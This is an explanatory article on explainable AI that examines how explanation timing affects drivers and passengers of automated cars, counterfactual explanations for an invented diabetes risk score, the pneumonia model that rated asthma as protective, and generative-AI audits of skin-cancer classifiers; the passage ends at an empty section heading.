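$$d=v\,(t_{\text{explanation}}+t_{\text{takeover}})+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration, about 8 m/s² for hard braking on a dry road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

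| Speed | Explanation | Takeover | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 38 m | 12 m | 78 m |
| 100 km/h | 56 m | 76 m | 48 m | 180 m |

In a simulator experiment at Delft (*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, 2025), a car travelling at 100 km/h prompted the driver to take over when it was seven seconds, or 194 metres, from a collision. An average driver who first listened to a two-second explanation would stop with roughly 15 metres to spare. Many drivers are slower, and mean takeover times across the studies in the review ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

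Drivers can act while a message is still playing. Listening then doesn't add to the distance the car travels before they respond, but the rest of the message can't inform what they do. At a normal speaking rate, the longest message in the Stanford experiment ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") takes more than two seconds, so the car began braking before the message ended.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover time alone does not capture safety, because the quality of a takeover also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites an experiment that compared warnings of four and seven seconds. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted faster but took over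 less well. An explanation could improve drivers' understanding, but taking it in uses some of the time they have to act.

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort explanations by how quickly they must be given: within milliseconds in an emergency, within seconds for a detected pedestrian or stop sign, within minutes for a change of route, and at any time after the trip. Explanations given within milliseconds are of little use to a driver, since even the fastest group in the review needed 0.69 seconds to take over. Explanations during a drive are therefore limited to a word or two of warning, or a display that is already on when the problem starts.

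Detailed explanations work better before or after a drive than during it. Before a first trip, a driver could study edited street scenes to learn where the car makes mistakes, as the volunteers in the OCTET experiment did with a flawed classifier. After a drive, a passenger who wants to complain or a developer looking for the fault has time to read a full account.

### Displays that reveal what the car has missed

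When a car does not detect its own failure, the driver gets no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, staged such silent failures for 48 drivers in a moving simulator. One group had no display. A second had a head-up display that drew coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected. A third saw the car's planned path as a green line on the road, and a fourth saw both. When the car failed, the box around a pedestrian might be missing, or the green line might run straight through the hazard.

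These conditions favour explanation. The experimenters drew the displays to match each failure, so there was no doubt about faithfulness, and every driver had practised on one failure and could expect more. (A display does nothing for someone who isn't watching the road, like the operator in Tempe.)

The study measured feelings, brain and muscle activity, and takeovers. Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust in the car 15.5 points higher than those without a display, on a scale where the average rating was 46. Seeing both the path and the boxes raised trust by 20.8 points. Boxes alone raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness of the situation by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded failures, and the type of display had no significant effect on whether they did.

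Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped indirectly, because they raised awareness and drivers who reported more awareness took over more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event. Someone who has just braked in time will probably remember having been alert, so the takeover may have caused the rating. For the planned path, an opposite direct effect (−0.342) also cancelled the estimated benefit through awareness (0.327), although the direct effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The path display made people trust a car that was about to hit something, and there was no sign that it increased takeovers overall.

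The experiment had only 12 drivers per display, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The paper calculates that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The experiment also counted a takeover as successful once the driver pressed the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel or turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees. It then skipped the rest of the scene, so it did not test whether the car would have avoided the pedestrian. On average, drivers took control 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h, that would leave 15 metres, barely more than the car needs to stop under hard braking.

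Drivers took over less often and later at night, and this effect was clearer than that of any display. The paper explains it with a theory of night-time vigilance, based on a claim in the discussion section that drivers reported higher awareness at night, but its results show that they reported lower awareness.

### Passengers who hear a wrong explanation

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated videos of faultless driving, each 10 to 30 seconds long. Each person watched nine scenes three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. One explanation was accurate, for example "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third gave the wrong reason and also the wrong action, such as merging right when the car was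 slowing down.

| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All of these are feelings or stated intentions. For the last row, participants were asked hypothetically whether they would rely on the car or take control, but they had no way to take control. Every video came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether an accurate explanation is better than none.

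Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations lowered confidence in the driving even though the driving hadn't changed. Losing confidence is sensible if the explanations and the driving depend on the same perception, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may be making other mistakes. It is less sensible if the explanations have little influence on the car's path, as with some driving models that write out their reasons, but passengers cannot tell which kind of car they are in.

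DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* reports a University of Michigan finding that explanations raised trust only if they came before the car acted. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car and compared announcing every event as it happened with a policy that sometimes delayed or omitted the message, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing.

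Passengers found the selective car less of an interruption (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale) but also less useful (3.71 against 4.51). Their trust was nearly the same (4.96 against 4.95). When a pedestrian crossed in front of a passenger who was watching the road, the selective car stayed silent. One participant objected that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

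The more people already trusted automated cars, the more they preferred the selective version, with a correlation of 0.79 between prior trust and how much more appropriate they found it. A car designed to please the average passenger might therefore withhold information from sceptics, who are probably the most likely to object when something goes wrong. Hamid and colleagues also found that passengers' pupils widened more when the car was silent, which could mean they were watching more closely or were just uneasy.

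Studies on real roads have also concentrated on feelings. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested 144 participants in real traffic to see how well breathing, voice and camera recordings reveal passengers' emotions.

### Knowing when to object

Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations would let passengers step in when the car is about to do something dangerous. Their best example is a real test in which researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 and sped up. A passenger who only felt the acceleration might think nothing of it. If the dashboard read "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", almost anyone would realise something was wrong and could press an emergency stop button. They would have time to do so, because even at a brisk 2 m/s², the car would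 need about 11 seconds to get from 35 to 85 mph.

The example works because the danger builds slowly, the message correctly reports what the car has misread, and the passenger recognizes the mistake and has a button to press. If a child stepped out from behind a parked van, the passenger would not have time to read the message and respond. The message might also be false. In the paper's experiment, which had no human participants, Atakishiyev and colleagues asked a general video model, Video-LLaVA, about six driving clips. It correctly answered ordinary questions about three clips and failed on the other three. When asked why a car was turning left, although the car was actually turning right, the model replied that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. In another clip, a car drove through a red light, and the model said the light had turned green.

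That last answer would reassure a passenger at exactly the wrong moment. Six hand-picked clips can't show how often this would happen, though, and Video-LLaVA was not driving any of the cars, so it could only guess at their reasons. (The paper's second experiment, by another team, examines which inputs influenced a program that follows the car in front. It is meant for developers.)

The passenger studies support one step of the argument, since Kaufman and colleagues' participants reacted to false statements. But they also wanted to take control in 63.5% of the videos with accurate explanations and 84% of those with the worst explanations, although the car drove perfectly in both. If they had had a stop button, most of their stops would have been needless. Nobody in either passenger experiment saw the car make a driving mistake, so neither can show whether explanations help people object at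 the right time. A proper test would use a car that sometimes drives badly, give explanations to half the passengers, and count both the mistakes passengers stopped and the times they interrupted good driving.

### A question from a stopped car

Remote operators have more time. A car moving at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres during a quarter-second connection delay, but the delay doesn't matter when the car is stopped. Remote operators can also change what the car does next, so they are better able than passengers or drivers to use an explanation during a trip.

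Remote operators work mostly out of public view. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven US companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help. Operators generally give guidance rather than steer or brake, although Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 of its vehicles, so there would be more than 40 cars per agent if all of them were on the road.

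On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

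In this real-world failure, the car acted correctly at first, but human advice then led it to do the wrong thing. The usual concern is the opposite, that people will rely too much on the system. All seven companies had assured the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame, but neither explanation fits very well. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a slightly delayed image would also have shown them out. The licensing policy that the office criticises covers Waymo's staff overseas, not those in Michigan. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

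The wording of the question may have contributed. It explained what the car was unsure about, but not what the car would do after each answer. "If you answer no, the car will pass the bus" would have been a small counterfactual explanation, and the car was stopped, so the agent could have taken a few seconds to read it. Researchers could easily test whether such a sentence prevents mistakes by showing agents recorded scenes, some with active signals and some without, and counting the wrong answers with and without the sentence. Existing research has concentrated on other parts of the job. For instance, in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people compared three ways of guiding cars past roadworks, with up to four cars needing help at once.

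Waymo had recalled the software a month before the incident in Austin because its cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026, federal regulators were investigating whether the fix had worked, after reports that the cars were still doing so, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

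## A diabetes risk score and the advice its counterfactuals seem to give

Many clinical models use a short list of measurements instead of camera images, so their counterfactuals need no image generator. A clinician also usually has minutes to read one, while a driver has seconds. A patient told, for example, "Your risk would be 50% if your glucose were 28 points lower" will probably hear medical advice to lower their glucose, but the sentence only describes how the model's output would change.

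### Three ways to reach 50%

The following model is invented and has no medical validity. It estimates a person's risk of developing diabetes from blood glucose (in mg/dL), age, and body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres:

$$z=0.04(\text{glucose}-100)+0.10(\text{BMI}-25)+0.03(\text{age}-50)-1.5,\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is a logistic model, which adds up weighted features and converts the total, $z$, into a probability. For a 60-year-old with a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 32, $z$ is 1.6 + 0.7 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 1.1, and the risk is 75%. Suppose a clinic treats everyone above 50% as high-risk. The risk is 50% when $z$ is zero, so a counterfactual has to lower $z$ by 1.1 to take this person out of that group. The table gives three such counterfactuals, with distances from Wachter and colleagues' scaled formula, which divides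 changes in glucose by 20 and changes in BMI by 5.

| Change | New glucose | New BMI | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose down 27.5 | 112.5 | 32 | 1.375 |
| Glucose down 20 and BMI down 3 | 120 | 29 | 1.6 |
| BMI down 11 | 140 | 21 | 2.2 |

(Making the patient 37 years younger would also work, so the search has to hold age fixed.)

Lowering glucose alone ranks first only because of how the formula measures distance. If BMI changes were divided by 10, the BMI change would rank first, with a distance of 1.1. With ordinary straight-line distance and the original scales, the mixed change would rank first, at 1.17. The patient and the model are the same in every case, and all three answers are equally valid, as are countless mixtures of them.

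Distance is also a poor guide to what people would choose. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 online workers pairs of ways to get a rejected loan approved. The workers preferred the closer one in 63.81% of cases, against 50% for guessing. One worker would rather have moved from a private to a government job than borrow less. Weighting each change by how hard the researchers thought it would be predicted choices even less well, because participants disagreed about what was hard. In a second study with about 40 people, a method that learned each person's weights and limits predicted their choices with 84.37% accuracy. These were imaginary loans, but there is little reason to expect patients to agree more about how hard it is to lose 11 BMI points, which is about 32 kilograms for someone 1.70 metres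 tall.

### Changing an input and treating a patient

Each row of the table changes one or two numbers and holds the rest fixed, but a patient's measurements don't change independently. Suppose that each BMI point the patient loses also lowers glucose by 3 mg/dL (another invented figure). Each point then lowers $z$ by 0.10 directly and by 0.12 through glucose, so a drop of 5 points is enough. The patient reaches a BMI of 27 and a glucose of 125 after losing about 14 kilograms instead of 32.

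A search that ranks by distance would put this result behind two of the others. Its distance from the starting point is 5/5 + 15/20 = 1.75, which counts the change in glucose even though the patient only had to lose weight.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) make this argument in general terms in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Their example is a person with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 who is refused a loan. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and the two changes together are enough to get the loan.

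They propose to search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input:

$$A^*=\arg\min_A\;\mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f_w(x_A)\neq f_w(x)$$

$x$ is the person now, $A$ is an action, and $x_A$ is the person after the action and everything that follows from it. Calculating $x_A$ requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features that differ in a counterfactual will in general produce that counterfactual only if those features affect no others. They also prove that, with a correct causal model, the lowest-effort action their method finds never takes more effort than a successful action taken from a counterfactual. For 50 people whom a model had classed as bad credit risks, actions taken from counterfactuals required 39% or 65% more effort on average, depending on the type of model.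 One man would have had to wait six years to follow his counterfactual, when borrowing $800 less and waiting one year would have been enough.

Side effects can also make the advice fail. If a drug lowered the diabetes patient's glucose by 27.5 but added 2 BMI points, the risk would be 55%, still above the clinic's threshold. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish features that people can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. Glucose is mostly the second kind, since patients change it through food, exercise or medicine. The nearest counterfactual in the table therefore gives the patient a target but no action for reaching it.

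The main weakness of this approach is that people rarely know the true causal model, as Karimi and colleagues acknowledge. If losing a BMI point lowered glucose by only 1 mg/dL, the patient who lost 5 points would end up at 60%. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), addresses this problem probabilistically.

A loan applicant usually gets what they want once the model's output changes, but a patient needs the disease to become less likely. Equations that link BMI to glucose predict the new score but not the patient's health. Skipping meals before a blood test might lower the score without helping the patient.

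*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) discusses an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes understand their glucose readings. Eating less carbohydrate at lunch affects the readings for hours afterwards, so a counterfactual that edits each reading separately may describe a sequence of readings that no body could produce.

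### Showing several answers at once

Since there are many valid counterfactuals, one option is to show several and let people choose. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a widely used method for this called DiCE. It searches for $k$ counterfactuals, $c_1$ to $c_k$, together:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\ell\bigl(f_w(c_i),y'\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

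The first two terms are the familiar ones for the desired output and for distance from the original. The third favors counterfactuals that differ from one another. $K$ is a matrix with an entry for each pair of counterfactuals, close to 1 if they are similar and close to 0 if they are not. Its determinant, $\det K$, is larger when the set is more varied. For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, the determinant is $1-1/(1+d)^2$, which is zero if they are identical.

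In the diabetes example, the glucose-only and BMI-only changes are 3.575 apart and score 0.95 for diversity, while the glucose-only and mixed changes score 0.74. With the weights Mothilal and colleagues used ($\lambda_1=0.5$, $\lambda_2=1$), the first pair has a slightly better total, even though the BMI-only change is the furthest from the patient. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes one at a time for as long as the decision stays flipped, so each counterfactual alters fewer features.

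Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals flipped the decision on four datasets about income, loans, credit and bail. DiCE may do less well on medical data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that the share that flipped the decision ranged from 68% to 99% across five settings on hospital triage data, but never fell below 96% on three datasets about income and lending. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, still describes DiCE as well suited to healthcare.

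Varied suggestions aren't necessarily sensible. DiCE's suggestions for earning more included getting married, probably because married people in the data had higher incomes. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed someone's education were impossible, mostly because the person gained a degree without getting older. Mothilal and colleagues removed these afterwards using hand-written causal rules, which again requires somebody to know the rules.

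Stefanowski describes another way to narrow the choice. A program collects counterfactuals from several methods, then drops any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the criteria were distance and number of features changed, only the glucose-only change in the table would remain. The BMI-only change would stay if the criteria included whether a patient can act on the feature directly, so someone still has to choose the criteria.

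### Three medical students and a diabetes dataset

In *DECE*, Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020) built an interactive display based on DiCE's approach. One screen shows a single patient, with a row for each feature. The user can lock a feature or limit its range, and each counterfactual appears as a line running through the rows. A second screen shows a group, with the patients' actual values above their counterfactual values, so the user can see which changes would flip the model's predictions.

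They demonstrated it on records of 768 women of Pima heritage, with a neural network that predicted diabetes within five years and was right for 76% of new cases. In their scenario, a medical student suspects that the model will class anyone under 40 with a glucose below 100 as healthy. (The paper prints the unit as mmol/L, which would make the limit about 18 times too high.) The model classes all 167 women in this group as healthy, but the display shows counterfactuals inside the group with a high BMI, a strong family history or many pregnancies. She narrows the group each time. The last exceptions all have a blood pressure of zero, which is impossible in a living person, so the zeros probably stand for missing measurements.

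Finding those zeros is a success, since a developer can correct them. The student's other conclusions are weaker. She ends with 86 women for whom the search finds no exceptions, and concludes that such patients are extremely unlikely to develop diabetes. But a failed search doesn't prove that no exceptions exist, and the model is wrong about nearly a quarter of new cases. She also notices that low blood pressure pushes predictions towards diabetes, even in a model trained on cleaned data. She reads that nerve damage from diabetes can lower blood pressure, and counts this as new knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but nerve damage is a complication of diabetes, and the model is supposed to predict who will get diabetes later.

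Cheng and colleagues also interviewed three real medical students, each with a year of clinical experience. After a 30-minute introduction, the students explored the diabetes data for 20 minutes. One said that the group screen helped her judge which patients might need treatment, while the other two thought it more useful for research. Those two wanted to use the single-patient screen with patients but were wary of letting patients use it alone, because patients' medical knowledge varies so much. One student asked for normal reference ranges instead of histograms, and another wanted to mark tests as not applicable.

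These comments are useful feedback on the design, but the interviews didn't measure whether the students predicted the model's output or caught its mistakes. Testing whether clinicians benefit requires experiments such as the one with stroke therapists described later.

### Noise and deliberate manipulation

The nearest counterfactual lies right at the decision threshold, so a small error can undo it. In the diabetes example, a patient who aimed for a glucose of 112.5 mg/dL but measured 115 would still be over the threshold, with a risk of 52.5%. Aiming for a risk of 40% would leave room for an error of about 10 mg/dL, but the patient would have to lower their glucose by 37.6 mg/dL instead of 27.5.

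Chukwu and colleagues tested this on recordings of heartbeats and other signals. They generated counterfactuals with four methods, added random noise to both the originals and the counterfactuals, and ran the classifier again. On one set of heart recordings, with noise at 0.4 times the signal's variation, the classifier still assigned the intended class to fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two of the methods. It still classified more than 65% of the corresponding originals correctly at three times that noise. Noise of 0.4 is a lot for a heart recording, but at 0.2 the classifier's confidence in most of the counterfactuals had already dropped, while its confidence in the originals had barely changed.

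CoMTE, the most robust method, replaces whole channels of a signal with those from a real recording of the other class. These heart recordings have only one channel, so CoMTE replaces the patient's entire heartbeat with another person's, which resists noise well but explains very little. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) adds a robustness requirement to DiCE and reports more stable counterfactuals, though they take longer to generate for some networks.

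Developers can also exploit instability. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can train a network so that its counterfactuals mislead an auditor. The attack relies on the search giving drastically different answers after a tiny change to the input. An auditor might find that two groups of patients need equally large improvements to be classed as low-risk, while a small hidden adjustment to the records lets one group qualify with much smaller improvements. The attack worked on Wachter and colleagues' method, DiCE and two others, so courts or regulators could be misled if they come to rely on counterfactuals. The researchers assumed that the developer knew which method the auditor would use, and they tested only neural networks.

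### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

A model that accurately reflects its training records can still give dangerous advice if those records are misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate model. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the patient who died the higher risk score 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

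A less accurate model learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital sent them home because of the prediction, they would lose the care that had kept them alive.

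The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have learned that pregnant women were low-risk because they also received aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, because they could correct that mistake by changing one weight.

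A counterfactual could have exposed the mistake. If the network's explanation for a high-risk patient had been "the risk would be low with a history of asthma", any doctor would have objected. But a search designed to give advice would never produce that explanation, because it holds medical history fixed as something the patient can't change. Similarly, in Mothilal and colleagues' bail example, one counterfactual showed that the model would have predicted no reoffending if the defendant had been white, which is useless as advice but is evidence of possible racial bias. Developers looking for faults therefore need a search that can change every feature, even though a search meant for patients should hold most of them fixed.

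### Models that people can read as they stand

Caruana and colleagues' own solution was a more accurate kind of readable model:

$$g(\text{risk})=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $g$ puts the risk on a scale where contributions can be added, as $z$ does in the diabetes score. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a small heatmap for a pair of features. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model ranked patients slightly better (0.858) than random forests (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). It also rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues suspect has a similar cause. A doctor can delete or redraw the curves for these features.

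In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that developers should build models like this from the start, because explaining a black box instead is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and Carlson doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and complain that most people never try to build a readable model. A related objection is that many explanations are simplified copies of the model, and such a copy must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the original.

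The pneumonia results support Rudin on accuracy, and so do Caruana and colleagues' results for predicting hospital readmission, where the readable model scored 0.7833 and the best unreadable one 0.7835. But neither comparison included a modern deep network, and both used features that were already meaningful to doctors. A radiologist would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel of an X-ray. Rudin gives examples of readable models for images, but they have to be readable in some other way.

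Defenders of counterfactuals can answer the objection about simplified copies because, as Mothilal and colleagues point out, a counterfactual comes from the model itself. But each counterfactual covers only one input, and the pneumonia team wanted to know about every other dangerous pattern the network might contain.

Even when a model is readable, someone still has to notice its mistakes. A doctor has to recognise which of the pneumonia model's 56 curves and heatmaps reflect past treatment rather than the disease. Reading a model also isn't enough to decide what a patient should do. Anyone can read the invented diabetes score in full, but they can't tell from its formula how much a patient's glucose would fall with weight loss, or whether losing weight or lowering glucose would prevent diabetes.

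## Skin-cancer classifiers audited with generated images

Doctors can read Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model because each of its features has a name they know. Skin-cancer classifiers instead learn from examples which patterns of pixels in a photograph of a mole to use, and those patterns come without names. They return a score for how likely the mole is to be melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and dermatologists mostly at the University of Washington and Stanford, audited five such classifiers. They described the audit in May 2023 in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and Nature Biomedical Engineering published the final version that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

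### Why heatmaps are a poor fit for skin

Dermatologists judge a mole partly by its darkness, number of colours and pigment pattern. These features are all in the same place, so a heatmap that highlights the mole doesn't show which of them the classifier used. A heatmap also has no good way to show features that cover the whole image, such as the tint of the photograph. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, makes this point in the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, and adds that knowing the region is enough for many other uses.

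DeGrave and colleagues first tried three saliency methods, including Grad-CAM. They could conclude only that the classifier might be using the mole, and not all three methods supported even that. Counterfactuals for the same photographs were more specific, showing that darker pigment, redness, extra colours and a hazy film called a blue-white veil tended to raise the classifier's score.

### Two versions of every mole

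| Classifier | Origin | Intended images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Copy of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the same data | Both kinds |
| ModelDerm | Academic, with a later version approved in Europe | Ordinary photographs |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Ordinary photographs |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | Ordinary photographs |
| SIIM-ISIC | Simplified copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

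Dermoscopic images are taken through a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of the skin. The auditors extracted the two apps' networks from the Android files. Developers of some other prominent classifiers declined to share their weights, so those classifiers can't be audited this way.

The auditors used 20,260 dermoscopic images from a public archive called ISIC and 889 ordinary photographs from a collection called Fitzpatrick17k. They trained a separate generator for each classifier on each set, ten in all, and each took between a week and a month on one graphics card. The methods behind the edited street scenes search afresh for every image. These generators learn to edit any image they receive. The user supplies a photograph and a target score, such as 0.1 to 0.2, and training minimises

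$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{realism}}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{return}}$$

The first term is large when a second network, the discriminator, can distinguish the edited image from a real one. The second is large when the classifier's score for the edited image misses the target, and the third is large when the generator cannot turn the edited image back into the original. An earlier version of the technique set $\lambda_3$ to 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3, and at that value people could see the differences between the original and edited images. The edited images are therefore not the closest ones that would change the classifier's decision, since a dermatologist might be unable to tell closer ones from the originals.

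The generator made a more benign and a more malignant version of each photograph, and the auditors compared these two versions with each other. Any change the generator makes to every image appears in both versions and cancels out, which avoids the problem OCTET had with rebuilt photographs.

The earlier technique could mislead an audit by adding features that don't affect the classifier's score. Its discriminator compared each edited image with real images that the classifier had given the same score. If photographs of melanomas often included a ruler, the generator would learn to draw rulers even if they had no effect on the score, because the images it had to resemble contained them. DeGrave and colleagues' discriminator compares the edited image with real images of every kind, so the generator doesn't need to add a ruler to resemble them.

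To check this, they trained a classifier on photographs without dots, then trained both kinds of generator on photographs in which every melanoma image had a red dot in the corner. The old generator altered the dot, which would have misled an auditor, and the new one left it alone. Real skin is a harder case because its features occur together, so a generator might still change an irrelevant one because the image would look odd otherwise.

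### What the dermatologists recorded

The auditors dropped pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and two dermatologists rejected images with visible defects. A photograph stayed in only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 ordinary photographs, and the auditors added 100 dermoscopic images, for a total of 960 pairs. Using the same photographs for all five classifiers allows a fair comparison, but it excludes any photograph that one generator handled badly, and those may include the unusual cases.

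Each dermatologist then worked through the pairs alone, without knowing which version was which or which classifier they came from. They picked the image they thought more likely to show a melanoma, then listed the differences between the two. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The auditors turned those answers into a menu for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still type in something new. Every 20 pairs took half an hour, so each dermatologist spent about 24 hours on the task.

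Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for every classifier on both image sets, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually raised the score, as it would raise a dermatologist's suspicion. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. More colours also tended to raise the score, as did a blue-white veil for some classifiers, most clearly SIIM-ISIC.

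Changes to the skin around the mole also affected the predictions. More prominent skin grooves made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to classify the mole as benign. Hair usually did the same in dermoscopic images but could have the opposite effect in ordinary photographs. A pinker image lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's. Some of these features may carry real information, since brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, and hair and grooves can indicate where on the body the mole is. Pinkness across the whole image is most likely a spurious feature caused by the lighting or the camera.

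In an intervention test, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. They chose colour because it is one of the few attributes that software can change precisely without altering anything else. The scores moved in the directions the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm, enough to lower a mole's score from 0.6 to below a threshold of 0.5.

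The auditors measured agreement between classifiers and dermatologists with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, so the dermatologists tended to disagree with ModelDerm about which version of an image was more benign. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most on both image sets, but other classifiers detected melanoma more accurately. Someone who chose the classifier whose counterfactuals looked most sensible to experts would therefore not have chosen the most accurate one.

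None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a third set, 282 images from Stanford clinics that they could not have trained on. The images cover a wide range of skin tones, and biopsies confirmed every diagnosis. They are probably harder to classify than average, because doctors had found each mole worrying enough to biopsy. The set was too small to train generators on, so the audit offers only indirect clues to why the classifiers failed on it.

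In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently went with a "malignant" prediction. The classifiers could be responding to skin tone itself or to dim lighting, which the generator may draw in much the same way. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes further tests that changed the brightness of the images, but their conclusions depended on the method used to change it.

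### How often and how much

The dermatologists' counts don't reliably show which features affect each classifier's score most. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but changing the colour moved DeepDerm's score the most. The count for a feature also depends on how many photographs it could appear in, how readily the generator draws it and how easily a person spots it, so a faint change with a large effect may rarely be counted. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared.

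DeGrave also warns that this type of generator rarely makes large changes of shape, so the audit may have missed the effect of a mole's size, and that the generator gives little information about rare features such as stitches. It also does not show how features combine. Some patterns may not have a name. For example, software can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find very difficult, and researchers have only partly worked out how.

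### Testing the audit on known answers

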